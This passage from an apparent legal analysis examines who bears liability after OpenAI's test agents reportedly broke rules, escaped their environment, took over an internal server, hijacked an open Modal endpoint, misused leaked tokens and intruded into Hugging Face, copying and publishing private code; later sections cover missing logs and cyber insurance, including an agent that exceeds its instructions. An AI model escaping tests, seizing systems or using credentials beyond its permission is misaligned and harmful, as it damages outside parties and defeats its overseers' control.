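OpenAI can say that it gave its agents a legitimate test, that they broke its rules, and that they escaped through flaws it didn't know about. Under AB 316, it can still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. That argument is reasonable for May but becomes much weaker over time. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken over an internal server, and two days later the tests resumed without the monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere. OpenAI may not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face, but courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A negligence claim by Hugging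 Face looks strong if the court accepts that its losses are recoverable.

Hugging Face also has a claim under California's computer crime law, which lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered it. Hugging Face has three years to sue, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and every record of the agents' actions. OpenAI had agreed to neither by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face hasn't published its costs, so it's hard to tell whether $100 million is close to its loss. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there are "structural reasons" why Hugging Face has not sued. He may have meant that companies like these depend on each other.

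Copyright could give others a claim. The agents downloaded private code and data and made some of it public. In *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, Ritti (2026) asks whether a developer is responsible for that. Copying without permission can infringe copyright even if the copier meant no harm, so the owner would not have to prove intent to harm. But American courts generally require a deliberate act by the defendant that caused the copying, and OpenAI would say there was none.

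Modal's technology chief told Nolan that its platform had not been compromised and that the customer had left the endpoint open. Modal can also argue that it had no relationship with Hugging Face and no reason to watch this customer. The best response is that web endpoints on Modal in 2025 were open to everyone unless the customer turned on a sign-in requirement. A host that knows some endpoints run strangers' code could require a sign-in for those. That is a good argument for changing the default, but probably not enough to win damages, since many legitimate websites have to be open.

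The customer with the endpoint was a victim too. It can argue that failing to secure its own system does not make it responsible for an attack on someone else. Hugging Face could reply that an open service for running code gives attackers a tool to use against others, and that requiring a sign-in would have taken almost no effort. Lawyers have discussed this kind of "downstream" liability for decades, but no court seems to have made the owner of a hijacked computer compensate the next victim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice came fairly close in 2010, when it held that the owner of a poorly secured home Wi-Fi network could face an order to stop strangers from using it to infringe copyright, but did not owe damages. Germany's parliament largely abolished even that liability in 2017.

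The open endpoint also gives OpenAI a partial defence. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), an American appeals court found that collecting data from public web pages was probably not access "without authorization". OpenAI could argue the same about calling an endpoint that required no sign-in. But this wouldn't cover the next step, taking full control of the container behind the endpoint, because leaving an endpoint open doesn't give callers permission to do that.

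The people who exposed their tokens were careless, some perhaps years earlier. They can fairly say that publishing a token doesn't give others permission to use it, and that nobody posting one would expect hundreds of AI agents to attack the site that issued it. Hugging Face might answer that they should have expected a leaked token to be misused. Even so, the tokens were only one part of the attack, and Hugging Face could have cancelled them once they were public. If a token holder sued OpenAI over charges or clean-up work, the holder's carelessness might reduce the compensation but wouldn't excuse the intrusion.

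Hugging Face may have to answer to its own customers. It can argue that the attacker was unusually capable and that it detected the intrusion within days. A customer could reply that flaws in Hugging Face's software let a dataset run code on its servers, and that the company failed to notice the misuse of its users' tokens. The agents reached little customer content beyond five datasets, so any claims would probably be small.

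### How missing logs change the result

In most lawsuits, the party that has to prove something loses if nobody has the evidence. When the lettings agency's tenants claim that the thief copied their passports, they can't prove it, because the file store didn't log reads. The missing log would help the agency in an ordinary negligence claim, but it may hurt the agency under the GDPR, because the agency has to show that its security was appropriate and a court could see the missing log as part of the security failure.

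Under the new product liability rules, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A company that kept no records of its agent's actions would struggle to rebut either presumption.

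Better logs rarely help a customer who disputes a bill for stolen usage. Under most contracts, the provider only has to show that someone used the account, not who it was. Proof that the calls came from a stranger's network may still persuade the provider to cancel the charges.

Once a lawsuit is reasonably likely, American companies have to preserve the relevant records. In federal courts, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. Automatic deletion after 30 days would rarely show that intent. For OpenAI, the dispute is now about access to records. The California Attorney General says the company answered subpoenas with mostly public information and heavily edited messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and engaged constructively with his office. Smaller parties may have deleted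 their logs before they heard from OpenAI.

### What insurers cover

Cyber insurance usually pays for investigating a break-in, restoring systems, notifying people and defending claims, but it doesn't always pay the provider's bill. By 2025 some policies covered "service fraud", meaning charges for the fraudulent use of cloud or telephone services, but often with a much lower limit than the rest of the policy. With a $50,000 limit and a $5,000 excess, a business with an $82,314 bill would pay at least $32,314.

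An agent that exceeds its instructions is harder to insure. Many cyber policies pay only after unauthorised access to the insured business's systems. If the bicycle shop's own agent refunds the wrong customers with its own valid token, there has been no unauthorised access. A professional liability policy might cover the customers' losses, but many small shops don't have one.

General liability insurance, which covers injury and property damage to others, is becoming less reliable for harm involving AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for other types of business policy. A few specialists do offer AI cover. Armilla, for example, began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 for losses from AI systems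 that perform worse than expected. Insurers' caution is understandable, because they have little claims history to set prices by and one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

Insurers also check what the business told them. In 2022 Travelers asked an American court to cancel a policy because the customer, an electronics manufacturer, had overstated its use of two-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation and lost its cover for a ransomware attack. Lowenstein Sandler expects insurers to ask which system acted, under whose authority, and whether the business can reconstruct what happened. A business that says on its application that it logs every agent action should make sure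 it does. Before buying, it should also get the insurer to say in writing whether the policy covers a thief running up a model bill with a stolen key, and whether it covers the business's own agent harming an outsider while using valid credentials.
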